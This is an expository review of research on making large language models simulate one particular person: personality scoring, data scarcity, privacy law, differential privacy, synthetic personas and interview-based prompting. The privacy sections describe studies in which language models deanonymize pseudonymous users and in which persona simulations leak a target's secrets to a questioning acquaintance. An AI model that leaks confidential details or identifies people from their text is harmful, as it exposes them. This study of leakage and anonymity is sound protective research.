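# Simulating individual human personalities with large language models: the personality-alignment problem and its difficulties

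## What it means to simulate one person's personality

Personality alignment is the attempt to make a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, talk, answer and decide as one particular living person, called the target person, would. The persona is the information the model receives about that person, such as a list of traits, an interview or ten years of email. When researchers build a simulation from one real person's data and test it against that person, they usually call it a digital twin.

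Suppose two people, Ruth and Marek, get this message from a friend: "I've been offered a better-paid job in another city. Should I take it?" Ruth writes in full sentences, asks how long the notice period is, and says she wouldn't sign anything before finding out what a flat costs there. Marek types "go!! you've moaned about that office for two years, worst case you come back". A chatbot that hasn't been told to imitate anyone will typically congratulate the friend, mention cost of living, career growth and distance from family, and offer to list the pros and cons.

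A simulation of Ruth has to reproduce her manner of speaking, including her full sentences and dry questions. It also has to match her opinions and preferences, such as her ranking of security above money, and make the choices she would make in situations her record does not cover, such as whether to lend the friend the deposit for the flat. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a simulation of Marek that gave Ruth's advice in his lower-case style would look convincing at first, because readers notice style immediately but can recognize a wrong choice only if they know what Marek really did.

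*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for digital twins, makes a similar distinction between what people say and how they say it. It divides content into opinions, memory and reasoning, and style into vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. The models tested did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory, so a model can imitate one part of a person's style better than another. The benchmark doesn't list decisions separately, which is a gap for anyone who wants to predict behaviour.

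### Who wants such simulations

Social scientists mostly want simulations to reproduce people's opinions and choices. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies with human participants are expensive, hard to scale and ethically delicate. A faithful simulation would ease these problems, but none exists yet. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. Product testers are buying simulations anyway. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy company CVS used 400,000 "agentic twins" from the startup Simile to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile advertises 85–99% accuracy, based on its own figures.

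Other people want a copy of themselves, which systems such as SecondMe aim to provide, or of a dead relative. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build copies of the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings. For these copies, manner may matter more than accuracy, so one that comforts a mourner could still be useless for opinion polling. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), in which 16 people talked to simulations of their own dead, advises designers to attend to familiar language, emotional tone, and style and rhythm. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, likewise reports that emotional fit may do more than perfect accuracy to make such a chatbot feel real.

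### Putting a personality into numbers

Psychologists' standard description of personality is the Big Five, which rates each person on five continuous scales. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and willingness to entertain new ideas. Conscientiousness covers self-control, diligence and attention to detail. Extraversion covers boldness, energy and sociability, and agreeableness covers kindness and sympathy. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel fear, anger or gloom often and strongly. Ruth would probably score high on conscientiousness, and Marek on extraversion.

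The scores come from questionnaires. A short one, the Mini-IPIP, has 20 statements, four for each trait, and OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description* gives samples: "Am the life of the party" for extraversion, "Get chores done right away" for conscientiousness. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the four statements per trait point the other way, so that agreeing with them counts against the trait. The scoring rule of IPIP, the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of such statements, is to flip the answers to these reversed items and then add everything up. With $a_i$ for the answer to item $i$:

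$$\text{trait score} = \sum_{\text{forward items}} a_i + \sum_{\text{reversed items}} (6 - a_i)$$

Suppose Ruth gives the two forward extraversion items a 1 and a 2, and the two reversed items, which describe a quiet person, a 4 and a 5. The reversed answers count as 2 and 1, so her score is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, on a scale from 4 to 20.

This makes people comparable but loses detail. Ten different sets of answers add up to 6, and 85 of the 625 possible sets add up to 12, the midpoint. Longer questionnaires recover some of the detail. Johnson's (2014) 120-item IPIP-NEO-120 measures six narrower facets within each of the five traits, and Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* uses 15 facets in all. But no number of facets would show that Ruth once lost money on a flat, or how she punctuates, so a model that receives only trait scores has to make up such details.

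### Where the default answer comes from

A language model starts out as a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer's computers have the model predict each next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the ones before it, and adjust the weights to make the actual next word more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including Ruth's sort and Marek's, and has no settled manner of its own. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good replies and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring model built from people's preferences gives each reply a number called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as homogenised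 behaviour. This happens because the preferences are pooled from many people, and a reply that everybody finds acceptable can get a higher average score than one that half of them love and the other half dislike.

So the list of pros and cons is a trained habit that a simulation has to overcome, and some evidence suggests that this is hard. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work with Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, in which training after pretraining made models from several families match people less well. Giving an off-the-shelf chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals on that benchmark.

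### Three tasks that look like simulation

Simulating a person is most often confused with adapting an assistant to suit its user. In an example from Guan and colleagues, two users ask about gene editing. One prefers a reply with clinical data and a discussion of off-target effects, the other a comparison with a "smart eraser" that corrects mistakes in DNA. Both replies may please their users, but neither imitates them. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, and personalization, where the model adapts to the user's persona.

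Playing a fictional character is closer to simulation. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) distinguishes character personas from "individualized" ones, which developers build and keep updating from one user's data. Everything there is to know about Elizabeth Bennet is in a novel, which is very likely in the pretraining text along with two centuries of commentary, but nobody can ask her a new question to check a model's answer. A private living person has left little in public but can still answer questions. TwinVoice includes characters from eight out-of-copyright novels alongside Chinese microblog posts and Telegram messages, and models scored highest on the novels. Du and colleagues suspect that real interaction is more demanding. Prior exposure to famous books may also explain part of the gap.

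The third neighbouring task is simulating a population, which is easily confused with simulating one person because the term "digital twin" is used for both. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes researchers who construct "digital twins" from demographic attributes and have a model fill in surveys on their behalf. This can work well for a population without working for any person in it. If 60 out of 100 shoppers would buy a toothpaste, a model that hands out 60 yeses at random gets the market share exactly right but agrees with the individual shoppers only about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that answers yes for everyone is right about 60 shoppers but predicts a market share of 100%. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study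 by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which simulated shoppers reached roughly 90% of human survey reliability, measured against 57 surveys with 9,300 respondents. That figure describes groups of respondents and does not show that any simulated shopper matched a real one.

Until recently, little of this work simulated private individuals. Mou and colleagues' 2024 table of representative work on "individual simulation" has only two headings, characters and demographics.

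### Two senses of "personality alignment"

The term "personality alignment" blurs the difference between simulating a person and suiting one. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, define it as matching an individual's preferences, "mirroring their behavior, thinking, and decision-making", which describes simulation. In the next sentence they call for replies that "resonate with the user's traits", which describes a considerate assistant. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper refers to "individual users or closely related groups", so the term also covers groups of people.

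Their experiments also test simulation and satisfaction separately. The main experiment tests simulation. It uses questionnaires from about 300,000 people (the PAPI dataset) and measures the average distance between the model's answer to each item and the person's own answer, where zero is a perfect match. A later experiment tests satisfaction. Human evaluators filled in the 120-item questionnaire, and the researchers fitted a model to their answers with Personality Activation Search, a method that shifts a model's internal activations while it runs. The evaluators then compared the fitted model's replies to general questions with those of the unmodified model. They preferred the fitted model 38% of the time and the original 31% of the time, and called a tie in the remaining 31%. This is a modest gain in satisfaction, but it is not evidence that the fitted model answered as the evaluator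 would have.

The two senses coincide only if people want assistants who resemble them. That is an empirical question, and *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of chatbots' personalities and how users perceive them, treats it as one. Marek, considering a job offer of his own, might well prefer Ruth's reply to the one he would have written. An assistant can help him by compensating for his impulsiveness, which a simulation would have to reproduce.

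From here on, personality alignment means simulation only: making a model's words and choices match those of one particular person. Du and colleagues put the task in a compact form. Let $H$ be the record of the person's past words and acts, $s$ a new situation, such as a message to answer, and $r^*$ the person's real response to it. The model $M$ receives $H$ and $s$, and its score is

$$\text{Score} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(M(H, s),\, r^*\big)$$

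where $f_{\text{sim}}$ is some measure of similarity. For an assistant that only has to suit its user, the user's verdict on the reply would take the place of the comparison with $r^*$.

### The two bottlenecks

This formula shows both of the work's bottlenecks. The record $H$ is scarce because people show their character most freely in private writing to friends, family and colleagues, which they have good reasons not to publish. Zhu and colleagues estimate that developers typically need around 3 million sentences to align a model such as Llama 2. Someone who wrote a hundred sentences a day would need 82 years to produce that much. Some methods need less text, but *Synthetic Personalities* points out that no set of inputs ever captures a person fully, so every twin loses something by design.

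The other bottleneck concerns $f_{\text{sim}}$. To train a model towards a person, a developer needs a reward that measures likeness to that person, but the reward signals in ordinary training barely reflect personality. A standard scoring model gives Marek's "go!!" the same score whether the target person is Marek or Ruth. The task requires a personality-sensitive reward, one whose value for the same reply changes with the target person. *PersRM-R1* (2025) attempts this with a scoring model that takes samples of a person's writing and rates how closely a reply matches their style. It also has very little data to work with, because a reward specific to Ruth has to come from Ruth's own words. The shortage of data therefore causes a shortage of usable rewards.

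In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) name almost the same two obstacles. They lack good, privacy-sensitive data on how individuals use chatbots, and robust reward signals for individual preferences. They work on personalised prompting, training a program to rewrite a user's request so that an unmodified model gives that user a more suitable reply. They generate the missing data by simulating users in a framework called PersonaGym. They therefore need conversations between people and chatbots, whereas a simulation of Ruth needs her side of conversations with other people. The rewards also differ. PersonaGym counts a simulated user as satisfied if the user sends no follow-up request. Ruth could be satisfied with a reply that she would never have written, so a reward based on her satisfaction would not measure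 how closely a reply resembles her own.

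## Why personal data are scarce and what privacy rules out

A developer who wants to simulate Ruth could start from her questionnaire answers, an interview with her, her private messages or her public posts. The records that are easy to get contain little about how she talks and makes choices. Her private messages contain the most, but she has the strongest reasons to withhold them, and some of their content belongs to other people.

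### What each kind of record contains

Questionnaire answers are the easiest personal data to collect and publish. The PAPI dataset holds them for about 300,000 people, and Twin-2K-500 contains answers to some 500 questions from each of about 2,000 people. But each person supplies very little information. An answer on a five-point scale carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, so all 120 answers to the IPIP-NEO-120 carry fewer than 280 bits, about the size of a 40-character text message. Questionnaire answers describe Ruth's traits, and her opinions where the questions ask for them, but not her manner or her reasons.

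An interview adds Ruth's own words. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-hour session yields roughly 100 to 150 question-and-answer pairs. Its dataset averages 671 pairs for each of 1,000 public figures, but the transcripts and names were not published, for privacy reasons. At the dataset's 85 words per answer, two hours would give around 10,000 words of Ruth's speech. That is good material for learning her life history, her opinions and her reasons for them. However, she is talking to a stranger, and what she says she would do for a friend may differ from what she does.

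Private messages are far more plentiful, and at least one team has worked from a ten-year archive of them. At a hundred sentences a day, such an archive would hold about 365,000 sentences, roughly an eighth of Zhu and colleagues' estimate of 3 million. The archive shows how Ruth writes to her sister as opposed to her boss. It also records some of her decisions as she made them, which no questionnaire does. But much of it will be routine messages such as "running ten minutes late", and it omits whatever she settles by phone or in person and any opinion that never came up.

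Public posts fall in between. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) collected posts from the social network Bluesky and kept users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, which left 650,000 people with an average of about 260 posts each. For users with fewer than 100 posts, the language model that turned the posts into life stories wrote very short ones or made things up. Posts show a person's opinions and public voice, but leave out whatever that person hides from strangers.

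More posts help only up to a point. The researchers split 250 of the generated life stories into single claims and checked each claim against the user's posts. The posts supported 58% of the claims for users with fewer than 20 posts, and 75% for users with 100 to 200 posts. The share was still 75% for users with more than 200. This is probably because a life story needs a childhood and a family, and people who post more don't write proportionally more about these, so the model invents the missing details.

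### Why a million strangers' preferences don't help

Companies that train chatbots have feedback from millions of people, usually a prompt, two replies and a note of which reply the person preferred. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing datasets are aggregated and anonymous, so they don't show what any particular person prefers.

Suppose Ruth and Marek both compare two replies to the friend with the job offer. Ruth prefers the one that asks about the notice period, and Marek prefers "go!!". With the names removed, the dataset holds the same comparison twice with opposite outcomes. A model can do no better than give each reply a probability of one half, which describes neither of them. A million more contributors would only make the estimate of the average more precise. A stable label for each contributor would solve only part of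 the problem. The developer would still need many choices from the same person, and Ruth's choices would show only which replies suit her.

The same researchers tried to get around the shortage by assembling users from forum posts. Over 90% of AlignX, their dataset of 1.3 million examples, comes from Reddit. They had a language model rate replies to a post on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness, then picked two contrasting replies and labelled one as the user's preferred reply. To give this user a history, they searched for 16 other replies with similar ratings, which 16 different people may have written. After training on the full dataset, their models identified the preferred reply from such a history 58–60% of the time (chance is 50%). With a written description of the user instead, accuracy reached 91%, but a language model had written the descriptions by comparing the preferred reply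 with the rejected one, so they nearly revealed the answer. The 58–60% is the better guide to how much a model can infer from behaviour, though these assembled users are probably more consistent than any real person.

### How a faithful record identifies its owner

Facts that are true of almost everyone can't help a model tell Ruth from Marek. Only facts that set her apart can, and they also tell a reader who she is. Suppose she lives in a country of ten million people, and her record mentions an occupation shared by 1 person in 100, a loss on a flat of a kind that 1 in 200 have suffered, and an illness that affects 1 in 500. If these are independent, the expected number of people who fit all three is

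$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 200 \times 500} = 1.$$

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the realistic example of a chatbot user who mentions being 35, working as a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, being two years into early-onset Parkinson's disease, and taking a specific drug. A colleague could quickly identify the user from these details, even without a name. Chen and Kumar (2026), in *Synonymix*, describe the same conflict in life-story interviews, where the depth that improves a simulation also raises the risk to the participant.

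A person's messages also contain information about other people. If Marek once told Ruth about a debt, her consent to share her messages doesn't cover his secret. Deleting his side of the conversation protects him poorly, because her replies often repeat what he confided. It also removes data the simulation needs, since it learns from pairs of a situation and a response, and Marek's message is the situation. Without it, a reply such as "no, and don't sign anything" has no context.

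The usual remedy is to remove names, but this leaves life events and writing style in the text. Before generating their personas, Rahimzadeh and colleagues stripped out names, handles, mentions, links, addresses and phone numbers. They then trained a classifier to predict from two personas alone whether one user followed the other on Bluesky. It was right 72% of the time on a random sample of the network, compared with 68–69% for classifiers given excerpts from the users' posts. In a tightly knit part of the network, it was right only 59% of the time. The researchers count this predictive power as a strength, which it is for studying social networks, but it also means that scrubbed text still contains information about its author's social connections.

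Other researchers have attacked anonymity directly. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. In their best setting, they found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten matches they proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. These attacks used public text, and a private archive gives an attacker much more to match.

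Finally, Ruth may change her mind. She can delete a file of messages, but their effect on a trained model is harder to undo. Each training example slightly shifts many weights, and later examples shift the same weights again, so no particular weights hold Ruth's messages. The only sure way to remove that effect is to retrain from a version that was not trained on them. Meanwhile, as Cho and Sun note, attackers can sometimes extract training text from a model or work out whether a given person's data went into it.

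How serious this is depends on where the developer put her data. If the simulation retrieves her old messages from a store, deleting them there is enough. If the developer trained a LoRA add-on for Ruth alone, deleting the add-on removes what it learned. But if her messages helped to train a model shared by thousands of users, the developer can't remove their influence in either of these ways.

### Secrets that leak in conversation

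Even when a person's data stay where they were stored, a simulation of that person can reveal them in conversation with others. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers generated four communities of simulated people, 48 in all, with nearly 32,000 documents, including messages, blog posts, purchase histories and chats with AI assistants. Some documents held a secret, such as a surprise party for a partner, with a list of the people allowed to know it. The researchers told five language models to mimic one of these people, using relevant documents retrieved at each turn. Another model then played an acquaintance and tried for up to ten rounds to get the secret.

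The imitations revealed the secret in 15.80% of conversations on average. The highest rate was 26.56%, for Gemini-2.5-Flash under direct questioning, and the lowest was about 6%, for GPT-5-Nano. Steering the conversation to a related subject worked almost as well as asking directly (15.28% against 16.31%). The leaks stem from the retrieval step, which picks documents by similarity of meaning without considering who is asking. It retrieved a document containing a secret 62.80% of the time, leaving only the model to keep the secret out of its reply.

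An instruction to protect secrets lowered the average leakage to 5.12% and left the retrieval rate almost unchanged, but under direct questioning one model, Kimi-K2, leaked more (18.13%, up from 14.58%). Five percent is still high for something that talks to people every day. If each attempt is independent, twenty attempts at that rate have about a two-in-three chance of exposing the secret. The leakage rates also include only complete disclosures, not hints. However, all five models are older than the current generation, and every conversation with an outsider was a deliberate attempt to get the secret, unlike ordinary chat.

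The opposite error, withholding a secret from someone who is allowed to know it, matters just as much for likeness. The imitations made this error in 36% of the relevant conversations, and in 28% with the protective instruction. Ruth would tell her sister about the party but keep it from her sister's husband. Her choice of whom to tell is part of her personality, so a simulation that tells everybody or nobody misrepresents her.

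### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under recital 26, data in which codes replace names are still personal data if they can be traced to a person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. That likelihood depends partly on cost and available technology, so more "anonymised" text counts as personal data as language models make identification cheaper.

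A company that builds a simulation of Ruth needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Ruth's consent can cover her own data, but the company needs a separate ground for Marek's messages. The most plausible is its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against his. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal health, political opinions, religious belief or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Ten years of anybody's messages will contain some of these data. Ruth can withdraw her consent at any time under Article 7, and then usually demand erasure under Article 17. The law relaxes some rules for researchers, but they still need a legal ground.

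The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out of it is insignificant. It added that a model built to reproduce a particular person can't be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it. A digital twin trained on Ruth's messages looks like the same case. Regulators can also order a company to delete a model that it trained unlawfully.

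The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so Ruth could probably build a private simulation of herself on her own laptop. It also doesn't protect dead people's data, although member states may choose to. But a dead man's messages still contain data about the living people he wrote to, which the GDPR does protect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data and its rules on using such data for AI.

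So the law permits simulations of consenting people, but it largely rules out a big public collection of private conversations, which would end the shortage. Privacy limits benchmarks too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues invented the communities in theirs partly because publishing real secrets to test whether models keep them would breach privacy.

### Invented conversations

Developers who can't get real conversations can use language models to generate synthetic ones. PersonaGym, the data generator that Ma and colleagues published in 2026 (not the 2024 benchmark for role-playing models with the same name), starts from a list of features, such as age band, profession and attitude to risk. It hides some features at random and turns the rest into instructions for a model that plays the user. This model sends a request, rephrased in the persona's style half the time, and a second model answers.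 The "user" then either asks for changes or stops. A third model adds typos, drops details or introduces contradictions, as real people do.

The result is over 10,000 conversations from about 2,000 personas, and each conversation costs around 25 cents to generate with GPT-5.2. Human raters scored the fit between messages and profiles 4.5 out of 5 and the plausibility of the added noise 4.9. But raters can only judge whether a message suits a profile, and some of the profiles combine traits that don't fit together. One published profile describes a user over 60 who is a beginner with technology, has never used AI, prefers code in Rust and likes very short queries. This user's third message, about a review of *Breaking Bad*, is about 70 words long. Real people's characteristics are related in ways that a list of features doesn't capture.

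The evaluation similarly lacks conversations in which people wrote as themselves. The researchers trained a program to rewrite users' requests, using the training conversations. On what they call a real-world test set, the program raised a language model's rating of how well the replies suited the user from 5.49 to between 7.10 and 7.35. They made this set by paying 99 people to edit generated conversations to fit profiles they had been given.

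In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to simulate the changing state of mind behind a user's messages, which profiles don't capture. They regard conversations between close friends or longtime colleagues as the natural source of this information, because such people know what lies behind each other's requests, but collecting these conversations requires consent and a great deal of annotation. Their simulator instead updates a record of the user's goals, mood and concerns at every turn. One model writes the user's message from this record, and another, called the Oracle, writes an ideal reply with access to the same record. A smaller model is then trained to produce the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone, so it has to use clues in the conversation to infer what the user hasn't said.

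Training on 8,244 examples derived from 289 personas raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 23.4% to 56.8% on a test of writing replies that respect a user's stated or implied preferences. Two other small models gained 27 and 41 percentage points. On three tasks about what a story character believes and will do, two of the three models improved throughout, but OLMo-3-7B lost 7 to 8 points on two tasks, even though it had become better at suiting users. Simulating a person depends on this kind of prediction. The researchers describe the simulated states as control variables, not as measurements of anyone's mind.

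### Personas from posts and from groups

Synthia keeps a link to real people by basing its life stories on their posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues sampled about 3,000 of their Bluesky users and had a language model write a first-person life story from each user's scrubbed posts. Models then answered opinion surveys in character, and the researchers compared the distribution of answers with that of real American respondents, using a distance that is zero when the two match. Synthia did about as well as life stories that a model had invented outright on one survey (0.35 for both) and better on the other (0.38 against 0.43). Neither method came close to the human baselines of 0.06 and 0.08. Synthia showed a clearer gain in coherence, with 18% of its stories contradicting themselves, against 63% of the invented ones.

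Even when a Bluesky user has written plenty of posts, a quarter of the claims in their Synthia persona have no support in those posts. The researchers say that a persona should not serve as a faithful reconstruction of any specific person. They never asked the users to take the surveys, so nobody knows whether a persona's answers match those the user would give.

Synonymix deliberately creates personas that don't represent any one real person. Chen and Kumar break each life story into a graph of people, events and interpretations ("economic insecurity drove her to study"), replace specific names with generic ones, and merge matching entries from different people. A random walk through the merged graph then selects pieces for a new life story. With 30 source stories, the largest contributor to a new persona supplied 13% of it on average and never more than 20%.

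The researchers tested what survived the blending by having personas answer questions from the General Social Survey. On the 69 questions with ordered answers, blending the life stories shifted responses less than adding them to bare demographics had (0.061 against 0.094), so most of what the stories added seems to have survived. On the 39 questions with unordered answers, the reported average shift was larger for blending, but the result was not significant. A language model had written all 30 source stories, because the researchers didn't want to expose real people's data to an untested method.

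The contribution figure is weaker protection than it sounds, because a reader could still recognize Ruth if the 13% that comes from her includes the flat, the illness and the job. A formal guarantee would deal with this, but Chen and Kumar put it off because 30 stories share too few entries. And if the blending works perfectly, the result can help someone study the class of 1985, but it no longer simulates Ruth or any other individual.

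### Differentially private training

Differential privacy provides the formal guarantee. The idea is that a training procedure should produce nearly the same result whether or not any one record is in the data, so that nobody can infer much about that record from the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible results,

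$$P\big(M(D) \in E\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in E\big) + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$, including one record can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and at most 7.4 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 2$. Developers usually achieve this protection by limiting each example's influence during training and adding random noise.

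Cho and Sun applied this to the model that scores replies. They trained it privately on 32,000 preference comparisons, then used it to choose among replies from an unmodified chatbot, which causes no further loss of privacy. On new comparisons, the scoring model matched the human choice 59–60% of the time for $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 2. Two rival methods, which add the noise while training the chatbot itself, reached 52–53%, barely above guessing. In their theory, the error due to privacy shrinks with the square of the number of records, so it is small for data from a large crowd but large for a small dataset such as one person's record.

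Cho and Sun's guarantee protects a single comparison and weakens quickly for someone who contributes many. With 100 comparisons at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor grows from $e^{0.5}$ to $e^{50}$, which gives no meaningful protection. A developer could instead treat all of Ruth's data as one record, but that guarantee would also prevent the model from resembling her. If training without her data almost never produces a model that answers as she would, then by the inequality, training with her data almost never does either.

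Differential privacy can therefore protect the people who contribute data to a shared model of how people differ in general. Adapting the model to resemble Ruth has to happen outside the privacy guarantee, with her consent and preferably on her own device.

### Can synthetic people teach a model about real ones?

The case for training on invented users is that what models learn from them transfers. Wang and colleagues kept the content of their benchmarks out of the training data, and their models still improved, so the models had learned something more general than the habits of 289 invented users. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) is a compromise that stays closer to real behaviour. It takes existing requests, many from real chatbot logs, and has a model rewrite each one in the voice of one of 743,010 synthetic personas, with separate settings for habits such as punctuation,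 typos and switching between languages. Models trained on the results adapted their replies more closely to the user's style without being told to. A simulation of Ruth also needs to pick up style from a few samples, and data from invented people may be good enough to train that skill.

The argument against synthetic personas is that they reflect a language model's picture of people rather than real people. When Doan and colleagues first let their models choose occupations, too many of the Swiss personas were watchmakers and software engineers. They then drew occupations independently of region, which removed the stereotype but also any real link between where people live and what they do. Style is also hard to imitate. As rated by a language model, 97% of the rewritten conversations kept the user's intent, but only 67% took on the persona's style. Messages grew longer for personas who write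 at length but barely shrank for those who write briefly, so this method would misrepresent someone like Marek, who writes "go!!"

Both sides can be right. Synthetic people can teach a model the general skill of inferring a personality from a record, provided that the link between the two is realistic. But conversations generated without any input from Ruth carry no information about her in particular, however many there are. To test the general skill directly, researchers could train a model only on synthetic people, give it the records of real people it has never seen, and compare its answers with theirs. Neither Ma's team nor Wang's ran that test. If a model passed, developers could get by with fewer of Ruth's messages, but they would still need some to predict things particular to her, such as whether she would lend her friend the deposit.

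## Simulating a person through prompts, interviews and memory

A developer with Ruth's consent can use her data without training a model on them. In the simplest method, persona prompting, the developer puts a description of Ruth in the model's input, or prompt, and asks the model to answer as her. If the prompt describes a cautious woman who writes in full sentences, the model is more likely to reply cautiously and in full sentences. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model can play Marek immediately afterwards if it gets a different prompt. How well persona prompting works depends on the description, which can range from a few adjectives to passages from ten years of messages.

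### Trait lists and written profiles

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 studies of persona prompting from leading AI conferences. Typical personas were a line long, such as "I love to go to Disney World" or "Openness: Extremely High", and few described a particular person. 43% of the studies targeted a general population without defining it further, and only 35% discussed whether the personas represented the people they stood for. Much of what researchers know about persona prompting therefore concerns invented people and may not apply to Ruth.

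A list of traits gives the model Ruth's Big Five scores, as numbers or as adjectives like "reserved" and "organized". It takes a minute to write, but the model has to invent the rest. A written profile leaves less to invent because it includes facts such as her age, her job and the money she lost on a flat. But somebody has to choose those facts, and a profile in the third person contains none of her own wording.

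In *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared short personas with interview transcripts. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 three kinds of persona, about 300 of each: adjectives that set the level of a trait, everyday statements about a person's likes and habits, and transcripts of interviews with real people. The models then filled in the 60-item BFI-2 in character, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 1,559 other people.

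With GPT-4o, the simulated people's average answer to each item correlated with the human average at 0.38 for the adjectives, 0.50 for the everyday statements and 0.68 for the transcripts, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. With Llama 3, the everyday statements did slightly better than the transcripts (0.57 against 0.50). Transcripts had a clearer advantage in reproducing which items real people answer much alike and which they differ widely on. Only the transcripts produced simulated people who tended to differ on the same items as real people, and even then the correlation was weak (0.27 with GPT-4o, 0.14 with Llama 3).

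### Interviews about personality

Wang and colleagues based their Personality Structured Interview on a theory by the psychologist Dan McAdams, who divides personality into three levels: traits, personal concerns such as goals and values, and the story people tell about their own lives. Its 32 questions ask for reasons and episodes rather than yes-or-no answers, for example what the person struggles with as a friend, what frightens them now, and how they got through a time when they didn't know if they would make it. A chatbot interviewed 357 students and working adults for an average of 34 minutes each, and the participants also filled in the BFI-2 themselves.

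Each model received one person's transcript at a time and answered the questionnaire as that person. With GPT-4o, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.51, ranging from 0.41 for agreeableness to 0.64 for extraversion. The simulated scores therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's real scores. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Llama 3 did worse, with an average correlation of 0.43 and an error of 1.27 points on openness.

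Wang and colleagues conclude that their half-hour interview matches or outperforms the two-hour life interviews that another team used to build agents of about 1,000 people. The published averages are close (0.51 with GPT-4o against 0.48), but the shorter interview did much better on extraversion (0.64 against 0.45) and somewhat worse on conscientiousness and neuroticism. No participant took both interviews, so differences between the two groups could explain the gaps. The researchers also did not test an equally short interview on other subjects, which would have shown whether focusing on personality helps. Some of their questions, about the participant's home town or favourite school subject, would fit in any life interview. The safest conclusion is that an interview can be much shorter than two hours and still capture someone's traits about as well.

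The participants also reported how often they helped colleagues and how often they did things that harmed their employer. In people, these behaviours correlate with certain traits. The simulations reproduced the direction of most of these correlations, except those with openness, but exaggerated their strength. Wang and colleagues attribute this to typical or idealized associations in the training text. Because the transcript presents Ruth as conscientious, a model simulating her would probably make the same error and have her cut corners less often than she really does.

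### From traits to choices

Predicting people's choices from an interview is harder than predicting their questionnaire answers, because questionnaires ask them to describe themselves, which they have just done in the interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour, with ten open questions and then three to five follow-ups that depended on the answers. The participants then chose what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas adapted from experiments in moral and social psychology, and GPT-5 tried to predict each person's choices from the transcript.

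It scored 40.0%, compared with 39.2% without any information about the person and 40.7% when everyone was given the most common answer among the other participants. Given the statistical uncertainty, any gain is at most about three percentage points. Adapting the follow-up questions to the person also made no clear difference. For the 26 people who also answered four standard follow-ups, accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the standard ones.

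Yet the same transcripts did contain information about personality. Given two guesses at which of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types a person had, the model was right 54% of the time with the transcripts and 33% without them.

Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check the transcripts behind 453 wrong predictions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's real choice over the alternatives. Ruth, for instance, might tell an interviewer that she values both loyalty and honesty, but never say which she would put first if a friend stole from their employer. In a second check, the model saw the transcripts and the dilemmas but not the people's choices. Where a transcript contained relevant evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice less often than the majority answer did.

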